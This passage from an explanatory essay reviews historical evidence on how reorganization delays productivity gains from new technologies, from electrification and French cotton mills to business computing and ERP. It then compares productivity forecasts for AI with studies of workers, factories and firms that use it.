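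By 1900, being near hydropower had raised labor productivity by about 4 percent in an industry with high power needs, relative to one with low needs. By 1920 the difference was about 11 percent, and it stayed there until 1940. (High and low here mean the 75th and 25th percentiles.)

The organization of work also changed quickly. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the industries that benefited most had more capital per worker. They employed a smaller share of skilled craftsmen and a larger share of low-skilled production workers, and their workers worked in a wider range of occupations.

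Fiszbein and colleagues can also reproduce the long lag. When they ignore location and compare industries nationally, they find no significant gain from electrification until 1930. Most factories were too far from cheap power to benefit earlier, so the early gains of the few nearby did not show in the national figures. The researchers conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable electricity, not the need to reorganize.

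They point to other signs that firms could adapt early. By 1895, a tenth of manufacturing patents already mentioned electricity. Much of the printing industry had switched to electric power by 1900. A textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, opened with electric motors in 1894 because the riverbank was too steep for it to use water power directly. General Electric had to design the motors specially, and they were reportedly at least six times as powerful as any it had built before.

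The result for 1900 is less certain than the one for 1920. Fiszbein and colleagues identify hydropower plants from a map published in 1912, and some of those plants may not have existed in 1900. When they instead use the 44 stations listed in the 1900 census, the results are much noisier, and the gain is visible only by 1920.

Some of the measured gain may not be extra output, either, because the data record the dollar value of goods, not the quantity. Output per worker rose mainly where firms were large, and Fiszbein and colleagues suspect that large firms responded to cheaper power by widening their profit margins instead of producing more. A wider margin raises the dollar value of output per worker even if each worker produces the same amount.

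A new mix of occupations in the census is good evidence that firms changed who did the work, but the census doesn't record factory layouts, so it can't show when firms moved the machines. Productivity near hydropower also kept improving for 20 years, and only a little over a third of the eventual advantage had appeared by 1900. Some of that improvement must have come from the spread of electricity itself, but some could have come from slow reorganization.

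These findings are partly consistent with David's account, since David and Wright also thought that expensive power held factories back until about 1914. The dispute is over how much of the delay would have remained if power had been cheap everywhere from the start.

Damron's records suggest that some of it would have. Factories within 30 kilometers of a hydropower plant were more likely to electrify, as Fiszbein and colleagues would predict. But cotton mills that ran on steam electrified sooner than mills that ran on water, whose owners had already paid for a power source that cost little to run. Corporations electrified more often than partnerships or single owners, mostly because they had more capital.

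New mills had no old equipment to replace, and after 1915 the great majority used electricity from the start. Of the 136 cotton mills that entered after 1919, 19 did not use it. Three of these had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. An old building or a lack of power lines could therefore keep a mill on steam or water power, even in the 1920s.

### Learning how to organize a mill

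None of the American data show factory owners working out how to use a new technology. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) comes closer with its study of French cotton spinning in the early nineteenth century.

Before mechanization, people spun cotton at home. The new spinning machines needed water or another power source, and owners wanted to supervise the workers, so production moved into mills. Several French manufacturers sold the machines, and people across the country knew how they worked. But there was no established knowledge of how to lay out a cotton mill or manage its workers.

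Juhász and colleagues collected records of individual plants from around 1800 and from the 1840s. For comparison, they included metalworking and paper milling, which also adopted new technology in this period, such as coal in place of charcoal. Both industries had worked in large plants for centuries and could fit the new technology into their existing way of working.

| Industry | Had to reorganize? | Rise in plant productivity | Which plants account for it |
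|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning | Yes | 82% | The least productive plants disappeared |
| Metalworking | No | 68% | Plants improved at every level |
| Paper milling | No | 33% | Plants improved at every level |

In 1806, productivity varied enormously among mechanized cotton mills. By 1840, there were no longer mills at the low end of that range, mostly because the least productive ones had closed and better-organized new mills had replaced them.

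The buildings are the most direct evidence that the mills' problem was organization. Early owners seem to have chosen the number of floors and the floor plan's shape almost at random. Later mills were much more alike, as if owners had learned which designs worked. In the early period, mills near a highly productive mill were more productive, which suggests that owners copied their neighbors. Juhász and colleagues found no such pattern in metalworking or paper.

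Juhász and colleagues found that mills that opened later were more productive during the early period, even after allowing for their newer machines. If owners had only been learning to run the machines, the oldest mills should have been the most productive, because they had the most practice. Later owners could copy a good floor plan instead of being stuck with a bad building, as earlier owners were.

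This is better evidence than anything from electrification that the need to reorganize can itself delay a technology's gains. It does not show how long the delay lasts, because the records cover only two points more than three decades apart. Moving an industry out of people's homes was also a far bigger change than rearranging machines in a factory. Metalworking improved by 68 percent without any reorganization, so a technology that forces firms to reorganize does not necessarily bring a much larger gain than one that fits in easily.

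### What the delay measures

The decades between the first factory motors and the boom of the 1920s include the time it took to build power lines, lower the price of electricity, redesign machine tools and wear out old steam engines, as well as the time firms took to reorganize. Nobody has separated these causes well enough to say how many years reorganization would have taken by itself, though electrification is often cited as evidence that firms need several decades to reorganize around a new technology.

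An insurer can buy access to the same AI model as its competitors on the day it comes out, wherever its offices are. So if Fiszbein and colleagues are right that the supply of cheap power was the main barrier to electrification, the delay for AI could be much shorter. But if the insurer's main problem is that nobody knows yet how to organize a claims department around AI, the French mills are the closer comparison. Existing insurers might then gain little for years, and much of the improvement would come from new firms that copy the best designs and drive the others out of business.

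## Estimating the cost of reorganization from business computing

Economists have better evidence on the cost of reorganizing work around business computers than around electric motors. They can compare what individual firms spent on computers with those firms' output, organization and share prices, but nobody recorded what factory owners across the country spent on rearranging their work around motors.

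At first, computers seemed to contribute very little. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock, 2020). Economists call this Solow's paradox.

Productivity growth eventually picked up. In a guest post for the Economic Innovation Group, University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson (2026) writes that US labor productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, about twice the rate of the 2010s.

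Solow was talking about national figures, where gains at individual firms may not show up. Around 1990, computers made up less than 2 percent of large US firms' capital, so even an excellent return on them would have had little effect on those figures. In *Beyond Computation*, a review of the early research, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) conclude that the link between computers and productivity emerged well before the boom appeared in the national statistics.

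### What firms gained from computers

In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) studied 527 large US firms between 1987 and 1994 to test whether those that added more computers also had faster productivity growth. Over one year, the computers contributed about as much as an ordinary investment of the same cost, but over five to seven years they contributed up to five times as much.

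Brynjolfsson and Hitt infer that firms were making other large investments that took years to complete, such as changing how they organized work. But measurement error could explain part of the increase. A large firm's computers are hard to count accurately, and random errors obscure a one-year change more than a seven-year change, so the short-run estimates may be too low.

*Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2002) examined what these other investments might have been. It combined data on the computers and output of several hundred large US firms with a survey of how the firms organized their work. Firms with more computers tended to give line workers broader responsibilities, let them make more decisions and use more self-managing teams. These firms also often employed more skilled workers.

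This pattern could just be a fashion among large firms, so Bresnahan and colleagues also looked at productivity. They found that computers and the new kind of organization were complements, meaning that each was worth more to a firm that had the other.

According to AcaWiki's summary of *Beyond the productivity paradox*, a 1998 article by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, firms that combined computers with decentralized work were about 5 percent more productive than firms that had neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off than if they had bought none.

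*Beyond Computation*, for example, describes a maker of medical products, under the pseudonym MacroMed, that bought flexible, computer-controlled machinery. Its workers kept many of their old habits, and the expected gains did not appear. Managers eventually moved the equipment to a new site with young, handpicked employees who had never learned the old way of working. Productivity rose so much that managers had the windows painted black to stop competitors from looking in.

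In *Intangible Assets*, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang (2002) tried to infer the cost of reorganization from share prices, using data on more than 1,000 firms. A dollar's worth of ordinary equipment should add about a dollar to a firm's market value, because a competitor could buy the same equipment for a dollar. But they found that a dollar's worth of computers was associated with as much as $11.80 of market value.

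Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang attribute much of the other $10.80 to assets that firms built around their computers but did not list on their balance sheets, such as new processes and trained staff. If those assets were worth roughly what firms had paid to create them, every dollar spent on computers required about ten more dollars of complementary investment.

That estimate has a standard error of about $4, so the data are compatible with anything from about $4 to $20 of market value per dollar of computers.

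### What company-wide software cost

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software gives a more direct measure of the cost. An ERP system runs a company's orders, purchasing, production, stock and accounts from a single database. Many large companies installed one in the 1990s, often one made by the German company SAP.

Before ERP, each department usually kept its own records. A sales clerk at a pump manufacturer might have entered an order in one system, and the factory would have retyped it into another under a different product code. With ERP, the clerk's entry reserves parts, schedules production and prepares the invoice. The departments therefore have to agree on one set of product codes and on who may change an order, and the people who used to reconcile the separate records need other work. An entry error that one department would once have caught can now reach all of them.

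Companies typically needed one to three years to install such a system. *Beyond Computation* cites a survey in which start-up costs averaged $20.5 million. Hardware accounted for less than 4 percent of this and software for 16 percent. Most of the rest went to training and to consultants who redesigned processes.

| Part of the start-up cost | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Under 4% | Under $0.8 million |
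| Software | 16% | $3.3 million |
| Redesign, training and other costs | About 80% | $16.4 million |

Companies therefore spent about four dollars on making the system work for every dollar of hardware and software. The true figure is higher, because the survey left out the time of the companies' own managers and staff.

The ratio depends heavily on what counts as the technology, so the four dollars is not necessarily inconsistent with the ten or so that Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang inferred from share prices. If only the hardware counts, companies spent at least $24 on everything else for each dollar of hardware. A forecaster who borrows one of these ratios has to apply it to the kind of spending it was calculated from.

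Performance often got worse before it improved. Andrew McAfee (2002) followed a high-tech manufacturer as it installed an ERP system. Deliveries became slower and less reliable as soon as the system went live, but within months they were better than before. Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002) found a similar pattern among US companies that had licensed SAP's software. These companies generally performed better than others, but their productivity growth slowed shortly after installation. Investors still valued them more highly, which suggests they expected the slowdown to pass.

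### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how the cost of reorganization can distort productivity statistics. Measured productivity first falls below its true level and later rises above it, so a graph of the error looks like a tilted letter J.

Suppose an insurer uses $1 million of staff, offices and equipment a year to produce $1 million of output, so its productivity is 1.00. It then moves $50,000 of those inputs from settling claims to redesigning how it settles them. Output drops to $950,000, but the insurer still pays for $1 million of inputs, so its measured productivity falls to 0.95. Once the new process works, the same inputs produce $1.1 million of output, and measured productivity rises to 1.10.

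The insurer's measured productivity fell during the redesign because some employees were producing a new process instead of settled claims. If they had built an extension to the office, accountants would have counted it as investment, which is part of output. Counting the redesign the same way, at its cost of 50, brings output back to 950 + 50 = 1,000 and productivity back to 1.00.

The later figure needs a correction too, because the new process is now part of the insurer's capital. Suppose using it costs 10 a year, including an allowance for the process going out of date and a normal return on the money spent. Inputs are then 1,010, and productivity is 1,100/1,010, or about 1.09.

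| | Measured productivity | Productivity with redesign counted |
|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| During the redesign | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| After the redesign | 1.10 | 1.09 |

Someone who started measuring during the redesign would report that productivity rose by 16 percent, although the true increase was about 9 percent.

These corrections assume that the new process is worth what it cost. If the project fails and the insurer goes back to its old process, the 50 of inputs produced nothing useful and the uncorrected figure of 0.95 was right. The late deliveries at McAfee's manufacturer were also a loss to its customers, regardless of what the accounts counted as investment.

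For a whole economy, the error depends on how fast investment is growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' formula for it, in simplified notation, is:

true productivity growth − measured productivity growth = h × v × (g_I − g_K)

Here h is the hidden investment that comes with each dollar of visible investment in the technology, and v is visible investment as a share of output. g_I is the growth rate of that investment, and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock it adds to.

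The last term produces the J-curve. When firms start investing more in a technology, their annual investment jumps, but their accumulated capital grows more slowly. The statistics then miss more growth in output than in input, so measured productivity growth is too low. When investment levels off, the accumulated capital is still growing, so measured productivity growth is too high. The error disappears once investment and capital grow at the same rate.

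Suppose visible investment is 1 percent of output and each dollar of it comes with nine dollars of hidden investment. If visible investment grows by 15 percent a year and the capital stock by 5 percent, measured productivity growth is too low by 9 × 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.9 percentage points a year. If investment growth later falls to 2 percent while the capital stock grows by 6 percent, measured growth is too high by about 0.4 points.

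A large hidden investment therefore doesn't always cause a large error. An earlier 2018 version of the paper estimates that each dollar of corporate research spending is associated with two to three dollars of market value. But firms have increased this spending at a steady rate for decades, so the missing outputs and missing inputs roughly cancel.

According to the 2018 version, the J-curve for software began in the 1990s and was still in its dip in 2017, because firms kept increasing their software investment. For computer hardware, investment had slowed, and measured productivity growth had already become slightly too high.

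The 2021 paper counts the hidden investment that came with hardware and software, and estimates that the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official measure. Syverson concludes from this research that a new technology can depress measured productivity for well over a decade.

 

The 15.9 percent is much less certain than a count of computers. It depends on h, which is estimated from market values because most of the hidden investment can't be observed. In the formula, the error is proportional to h. If each dollar of computers and software corresponded to $3 of market value instead of $10, h would be 2 instead of 9, and the error would be less than a quarter as large.

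### Did reorganization cause the gains?

Well-run firms may buy more computers, organize their staff better and earn higher profits, even if the computers contribute little. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's 2003 study partly deals with this problem by comparing each firm with itself over time, as Damron did with cotton mills. But a new chief executive might still buy computers and make other improvements in the same year.

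Bresnahan and colleagues cannot rule this out as easily, because they surveyed firms' organization in the mid-1990s and did not observe the firms reorganizing. They found that computers and decentralized work go together in productive firms, which does not establish what would happen if an ordinary firm adopted both.

*Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) provides a better test, using workplaces in Europe that belonged to US multinationals. These workplaces got more out of their computers than workplaces owned by other multinationals did. If the American boom had come from something about the United States itself, such as its laws or its large market, they should have gained no more from computers than their neighbors.

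The same was true of workplaces that changed hands. A workplace's computers became more productive after a US multinational bought it, but not after a multinational from another country did. This comparison is useful because both groups went through the disruption of a takeover, though US buyers might have been better at picking workplaces that were about to improve.

Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen attribute most of the American advantage to how firms managed people, including how readily they promoted good performers and dealt with poor ones. This supports the view that gains from computers depend on organization, but it does not measure the cost of reorganizing. US firms may have used computers well because they already had suitable practices.

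Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2006) studied 623 large US companies that bought business software from one vendor. The records gave separate dates for when a company bought a system and when it went live. If success had led companies to buy enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, the buyers should already have been doing well at the time of purchase. They found no link between performance and buying an ERP system, but a positive link between performance and going live. Companies that had gained from ERP then tended to buy more software, so in later data causation runs both ways.

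Failed projects are harder to correct for, because a company that abandons its system never has a go-live date, and a company that goes bankrupt may drop out of the data. Suppose that 100 insurers each spend 50 on a redesign, 70 of them raise their output by 100 a year, and 30 give up. Researchers who studied only the successful insurers would find an annual gain of 100 for a cost of 50. Across all 100 insurers, the average annual gain is 70, and the cost per successful redesign is about 71.

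To avoid this error, researchers have to follow every firm from the day it commits to a project and include the failures in the average. The vendor's purchase records make this possible in principle, though they leave out firms that considered a system and decided against it.

Share prices are also an imperfect measure, because investors may pay more for a company when they like its managers or its market, and their opinions can change quickly. Subtracting the value of Yahoo's physical assets from its market value would have put its hidden assets at over $100 billion in 2000 and at less than a third of that in 2003, though its staff and processes had surely not lost their usefulness that fast.

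US productivity growth slowed after 2004, and Syverson's 2022 slides, *The Productivity J-Curve*, report slowdowns in 27 of 32 OECD countries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that US GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019 if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate.

The 2018 version of the paper tests whether the J-curve explains the slowdown, and finds that counting firms' hidden investment in new processes, which the statistics missed, makes the slowdown larger. Measured annual TFP growth was 1.23 percentage points lower in 2005–2017 than in 1995–2004. With hidden investment counted, it was 1.68 points lower, because the correction adds more to growth during the boom than after it. The test assumes that each dollar of visible investment came with the same amount of hidden investment throughout. If the hidden amount per dollar had risen, the slowdown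 would look smaller.

A firm that finishes reorganizing can remain more productive without continuing to improve at the same rate, so the slowdown does not show that the earlier gains were illusory. But it is a reason not to assume that weak productivity figures will be followed by a boom. The figures would also be weak if the technology were simply not very useful. Telling that apart from hidden investment requires evidence of the investment itself, such as staff time spent on redesign.

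### Adding the cost to a forecast

A forecaster who starts from task scores can include reorganization by estimating four more quantities:

- how much firms will spend on the technology each year, as a share of output
- how much they will spend on reorganization for each dollar of that
- how long they will wait before the gains begin
- how much larger the gains will be because of the reorganization

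The effect on measured productivity in any year is then roughly the gain so far minus that year's hidden spending on reorganization.

Suppose that task savings add up to a 5 percent gain in productivity, and a simple forecast spreads it evenly over ten years. Suppose also that firms spend 0.3 percent of output a year on AI software for the first five years. If they need four dollars of reorganization for each dollar of software, as with ERP, the hidden spending is 1.2 percent of output a year for those five years and drops to 0.3 percent afterward. The gains begin after the second year and grow evenly until the tenth.

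| Year | Task savings spread evenly | With the cost and delay of reorganization | With a larger final gain of 8% as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0% | −1.2% | −1.2% |
| 5 | +2.5% | +0.7% | +1.8% |
| 10 | +5.0% | +4.7% | +7.7% |

The middle forecast subtracts the cost of reorganization but counts only the savings from doing existing tasks faster. That would make sense if firms had to reorganize just to get those savings. If reorganization also lets them drop unnecessary steps, as when the claims office let simple files skip the sign-off desk, the forecaster should include the extra gain. The last column includes it, and is below the simple forecast in year 5 but well above it in year 10.

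Measured productivity in the early years depends mostly on the ratio of hidden to visible spending. If firms spent ten dollars on reorganization per dollar of software, which is closer to the estimate from share prices, hidden spending would be 3 percent of output. Assuming a final gain of 5 percent, measured productivity would then be 3 percent below its starting path in year 2 and about 1 percent below it in year 5.

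Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same cost twice. An estimate of AI's benefits from firms that are still reorganizing already includes some of the disruption, while an estimate from a trial that gives workers an AI tool for an afternoon includes almost none. Forecasters should also subtract only spending that the statistics treat as an ordinary expense, because GDP already counts purchased software as investment.

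The ERP ratio may not apply to AI. A claims handler can start using a chatbot without agreeing on product codes with other departments, so simple uses may need much less than four dollars of reorganization per dollar of software. An insurer that lets AI pay claims automatically has to redesign its checks, its records and its staff's jobs, which is much more like installing ERP. A forecast that combines the small reorganization cost of the chatbot with the large gain from the redesigned department would be too optimistic from the first year.

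## Comparing forecasts with workers and firms that use AI

By 2026, forecasters could judge AI by direct evidence of its effects as well as by the history of electric motors and business computers. Researchers had timed people working with and without AI, followed firms that adopted it, and looked for its effects in national statistics. The measured gains generally shrink from individual tasks to firms to the national economy. Many workers finish tasks much faster, but most executives see no change in their firm's productivity, and national productivity growth has risen only modestly.

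The four common explanations are that firms have not yet reorganized their work, that the AI was too weak during the period studied, that the statistics miss some of the gains, and that too little time has passed. A forecaster needs to know which is right, because a better model could solve the problem of weak AI within months but might do little for a firm that has not reorganized.

### Timing workers with and without AI

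In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it. The assistant used a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which predates ChatGPT. It suggested replies during a chat, and the agent could edit or ignore them.

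Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. The least experienced and least skilled agents gained the most. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

This job suits a forecast based on task savings unusually well. Agents spend most of their day answering customers, another customer is usually waiting, and nobody has to sign off on each reply. Agents can use the time they save on one chat to answer the next customer, without any reorganization.

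Productivity gains from AI tend to be smaller in more realistic settings. In a September 2025 review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found gains of about 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. Gains were generally lower still in natural experiments, where researchers study the introduction of AI without controlling it. More than 70 percent of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, and most of the studies tested GPT models.

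One trial with harder tasks found that AI slowed people down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers flipped a virtual coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

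In one study, developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists had predicted a 39 percent reduction, and machine learning experts 38 percent. A forecaster who asks people how much time AI saves them can therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

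The trial also raises doubts about one of the inputs to Aghion and Bunel's GDP estimate, an experiment that found a 56 percent productivity gain for programmers using AI. Those programmers wrote a basic web server that had to pass automated tests, while METR's developers were changing projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code, for reviewers with very high standards.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were switching to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) published the results in February. A negative number means AI saved time.

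| Developers | AI in use | Change in time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025, mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned for the second | Late 2025, including agents | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | Late 2025, including agents | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the second trial does not establish that AI saved time. METR considers these estimates of time saved unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and the trial paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first, so the people who expected the most from AI tended not to join. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours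 with AI and 20 without it. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

The returning developers went from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up, even though the trial did not reorganize their projects. This fits the explanation that the AI of early 2025 was too weak for this kind of work. But the developers also gained practice with AI between the two results, so better models may not account for all of the change.

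In a newer pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave all participants the same task so that nobody could hold back the tasks best suited to AI. They had eight hours of working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning AI models, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

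That is a large gain from a better model alone. But the pilot compares two models, so it cannot show how much either saves compared with working without AI. The task also had an unusually clear measure of success, the program's running time.

### Why speed on a task differs from value on the job

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much.

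Both answers can be right, because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. METR (2026) illustrates this with a software engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half making code changes. Each document and each code change takes an hour. If AI halves the time for a code change and the engineer still divides the day equally, daily output rises from four code changes to eight, while the number of documents stays at four.

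The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33 percent. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50 percent. The gain in value is usually between the two and depends on how well extra code makes up for a lack of documents. METR's example measures value as the square root of documents times code changes. The right-hand column below shows what happens if a code change used to take five hours and now takes one.

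| What the researcher compares | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the old day's work | +33% | +67% |
| Value of a day's work | +41% | +124% |
| Time for the new day's work | +50% | +200% |

The more unevenly AI speeds up tasks, the more the choice of measure matters. Most trials that fix the tasks in advance are closer to the top row, so they can miss some of the benefit of moving to different work. Estimates from people who think about everything they did with AI last week are closer to the bottom row and tend to overstate its value.

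METR uses the name "Cadillac task" for something people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, a claims handler might have AI write a ten-page history of the insured house for every file. Each history would have taken a day by hand and now takes minutes, so the measured speed-up is very large, but the insurer settles no more claims than before and the customer may never read the history.

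The same problem affects Anthropic's original productivity estimate, which applied the 80 percent time saving from Claude conversations to whole O\*NET tasks. A task such as "preparing memos and reports" includes many different pieces of work, and people probably bring Claude the ones it does best, so METR thinks the estimate is probably too high. The later corrections for failures and bottlenecks do not fix this, because they also assume that every piece of work within an O\*NET task gets the same speed-up.

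The answers about value may also be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged their speed, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It found public work by only two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

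Even so, a true gain of 1.4 times would be large for people who write software or do research. But we could infer little from it about the rest of the workforce, or about whether a company earns more when its engineers write more code.

### Danish workers and workplaces

Denmark has the best records for following AI use from individual workers to their employers. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) combines surveys with monthly government data on pay, hours and jobs. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered its main survey in late 2024. They worked in 11 occupations with high exposure to AI, such as accounting, software development, office work and teaching. The data end in December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, so the results cover chatbots, not the agents that came later.

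Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no effect on pay or hours, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The same was true of daily users and people who reported large productivity gains. Total employment and wage bills at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change relative to other workplaces.

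Output can rise while pay and hours stay the same, because an employer can keep the whole benefit, or workers can do more in the same hours for the same pay. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not test whether firms that used chatbots produced more.

But the time savings were small to begin with, averaging 3 percent in an earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025). If half of a job's hours went to exposed tasks, and AI at least halved the time for all of them, the job would take at least 25 percent less time. Most of the expected time saving was therefore missing before employers could turn it into output or pay.

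Employers seem to affect how much people use AI. Where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 percent of workers had tried them at work and 7 percent used them daily. Where the employer encouraged chatbots, provided its own and trained staff, 93 percent had tried them and 28 percent used them daily. In these workplaces, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Firms that promote AI may employ people who would have used it anyway, but the pattern holds when Humlum and Vestergaard account for differences in workers' tasks and in firms' size, age and productivity.

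Some reorganization had also begun. About 85 percent of users said they spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks. AI had created entirely new tasks for 8 percent of users where employers had taken no initiative and for about 17 percent where they had. About 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26 percent involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing rules for its use.

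AI also created work for people who did not use it. Ten percent of teachers who did not use chatbots had extra tasks because of them, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use. An exposure score for teaching counts tasks AI could help with, such as writing lesson plans, but leaves out the time teachers spend checking whether students used AI to do their homework.

Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some employers may be in the dip of a productivity J-curve. Users' new tasks give a rough idea of how large the hidden spending on reorganization could be. If 17 percent of users have new tasks and about a quarter of those tasks involve fitting AI into the workplace, around 4 percent of users may be doing this work. Even if each of them spent one day a week on it, that would be less than 1 percent of all users' time. Managers and IT departments would add to the total, but such spending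 seems unlikely to hide a very large gain.

A simpler explanation of the Danish results is that workers made little use of fairly weak chatbots. The results are strong evidence against forecasts that the first chatbots would rapidly change pay and employment, but much weaker evidence about what agents will do in firms that have had longer to adapt.

One finding does hint at later gains. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to change occupation after ChatGPT's release, often moving into IT support or office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. People often get a raise when they change jobs, so AI may not have caused the difference, but a study of pay within existing jobs would miss any gains that come from changing jobs.

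### American factories that lost productivity first

The best evidence that AI can make a firm less productive before it helps comes from manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses US Census Bureau surveys from 2017 and 2021, so its results cover AI from before ChatGPT, such as cameras that inspect products and software that forecasts sales or plans maintenance. About 23 percent of factories used some form of AI by 2021.

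Factories that used more AI were less productive at first. After accounting for many other differences between factories, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity.

A factory might adopt AI because its productivity is already low. To account for this, McElheran and colleagues made a second estimate, using differences in whether a lack of AI skills had kept factories from adopting it, and found a productivity loss of about 44 percent. They stress that this figure applies only to factories whose decision depended on having those skills, not to digitally advanced ones that would have adopted AI anyway. Using it in a forecast for the average firm would therefore be a mistake.

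Factories that used AI also had more half-finished goods waiting between steps, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. These changes suggest that part of the loss was real disruption, which the basic J-curve model treats as useful investment. If statisticians had merely failed to count valuable new processes as investment, half-finished goods would have had no obvious reason to pile up.

Older factories lost the most. About half of their loss was associated with a decline in structured management practices, such as regularly reviewing performance figures and tracing problems to their causes. AI seems to have interfered with a system that worked. Workers at younger factories had less to unlearn, as did the handpicked employees at the medical products maker that had to move its new machines to another site.

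Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger factories, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labor productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, heavier AI users grew their workforce by about 0.8 percent over four years, while employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5 percent.

These later gains apply only to businesses that survived. If AI helped put some factories out of business, comparing only the survivors makes adoption look better than it was. McElheran and colleagues also don't know what year each factory adopted AI, so they cannot say how long the dip lasted.

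This supports the slow-reorganization explanation better than anything in the Danish data, but it may not carry over to offices. A factory that lets AI control a production line has to coordinate machines, inventory and workers, while a claims handler who asks a chatbot to draft a letter can ignore a bad draft.

### What executives see, and what startups can learn

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 percent of the executives said it had not measurably affected either employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. These figures are as reported in *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai.

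The executives' answers cover roughly the period since ChatGPT's release. For most of that time, firms used chatbots and early coding tools, and capable agents arrived only toward the end.

The executives' answers are compatible with a small average gain in productivity. If one in five equally sized firms became 5 percent more productive and the rest did not change, overall productivity would rise by 1 percent, even though 80 percent of executives would correctly report no effect. Executives may also overlook a gain of 1 or 2 percent at their own firm, because sales and staffing often change by more than that for other reasons.

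About two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, and the average was only 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubles someone's speed during those 1.5 hours, it saves them another 1.5 hours, or less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Their employees may use it more, but a firm where people use AI this little would not see a large gain, however good the models were.

In the same article, Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum blames leadership, staff and processes. She thinks the technology is already good enough for many uses, but that companies run isolated pilot projects that don't build on one another. She says small startups find it much easier to change than large companies. This matches what McElheran and colleagues found in younger factories, though young firms aren't always small.

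In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) tested part of this explanation through an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. They gave some of the startups information about how other firms had reorganized production around AI. Those startups found 44 percent more uses for AI, many of them in product development.

All the startups could buy the same AI, so the difference came from knowing where to use it. A firm has to discover where and how AI creates value in its production process, which Kim and colleagues call the mapping problem.

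The owners of early French cotton mills had a similar problem, but information about AI can spread much faster because a firm can read about a competitor's methods without visiting its building. If lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, the delay could be fairly short.

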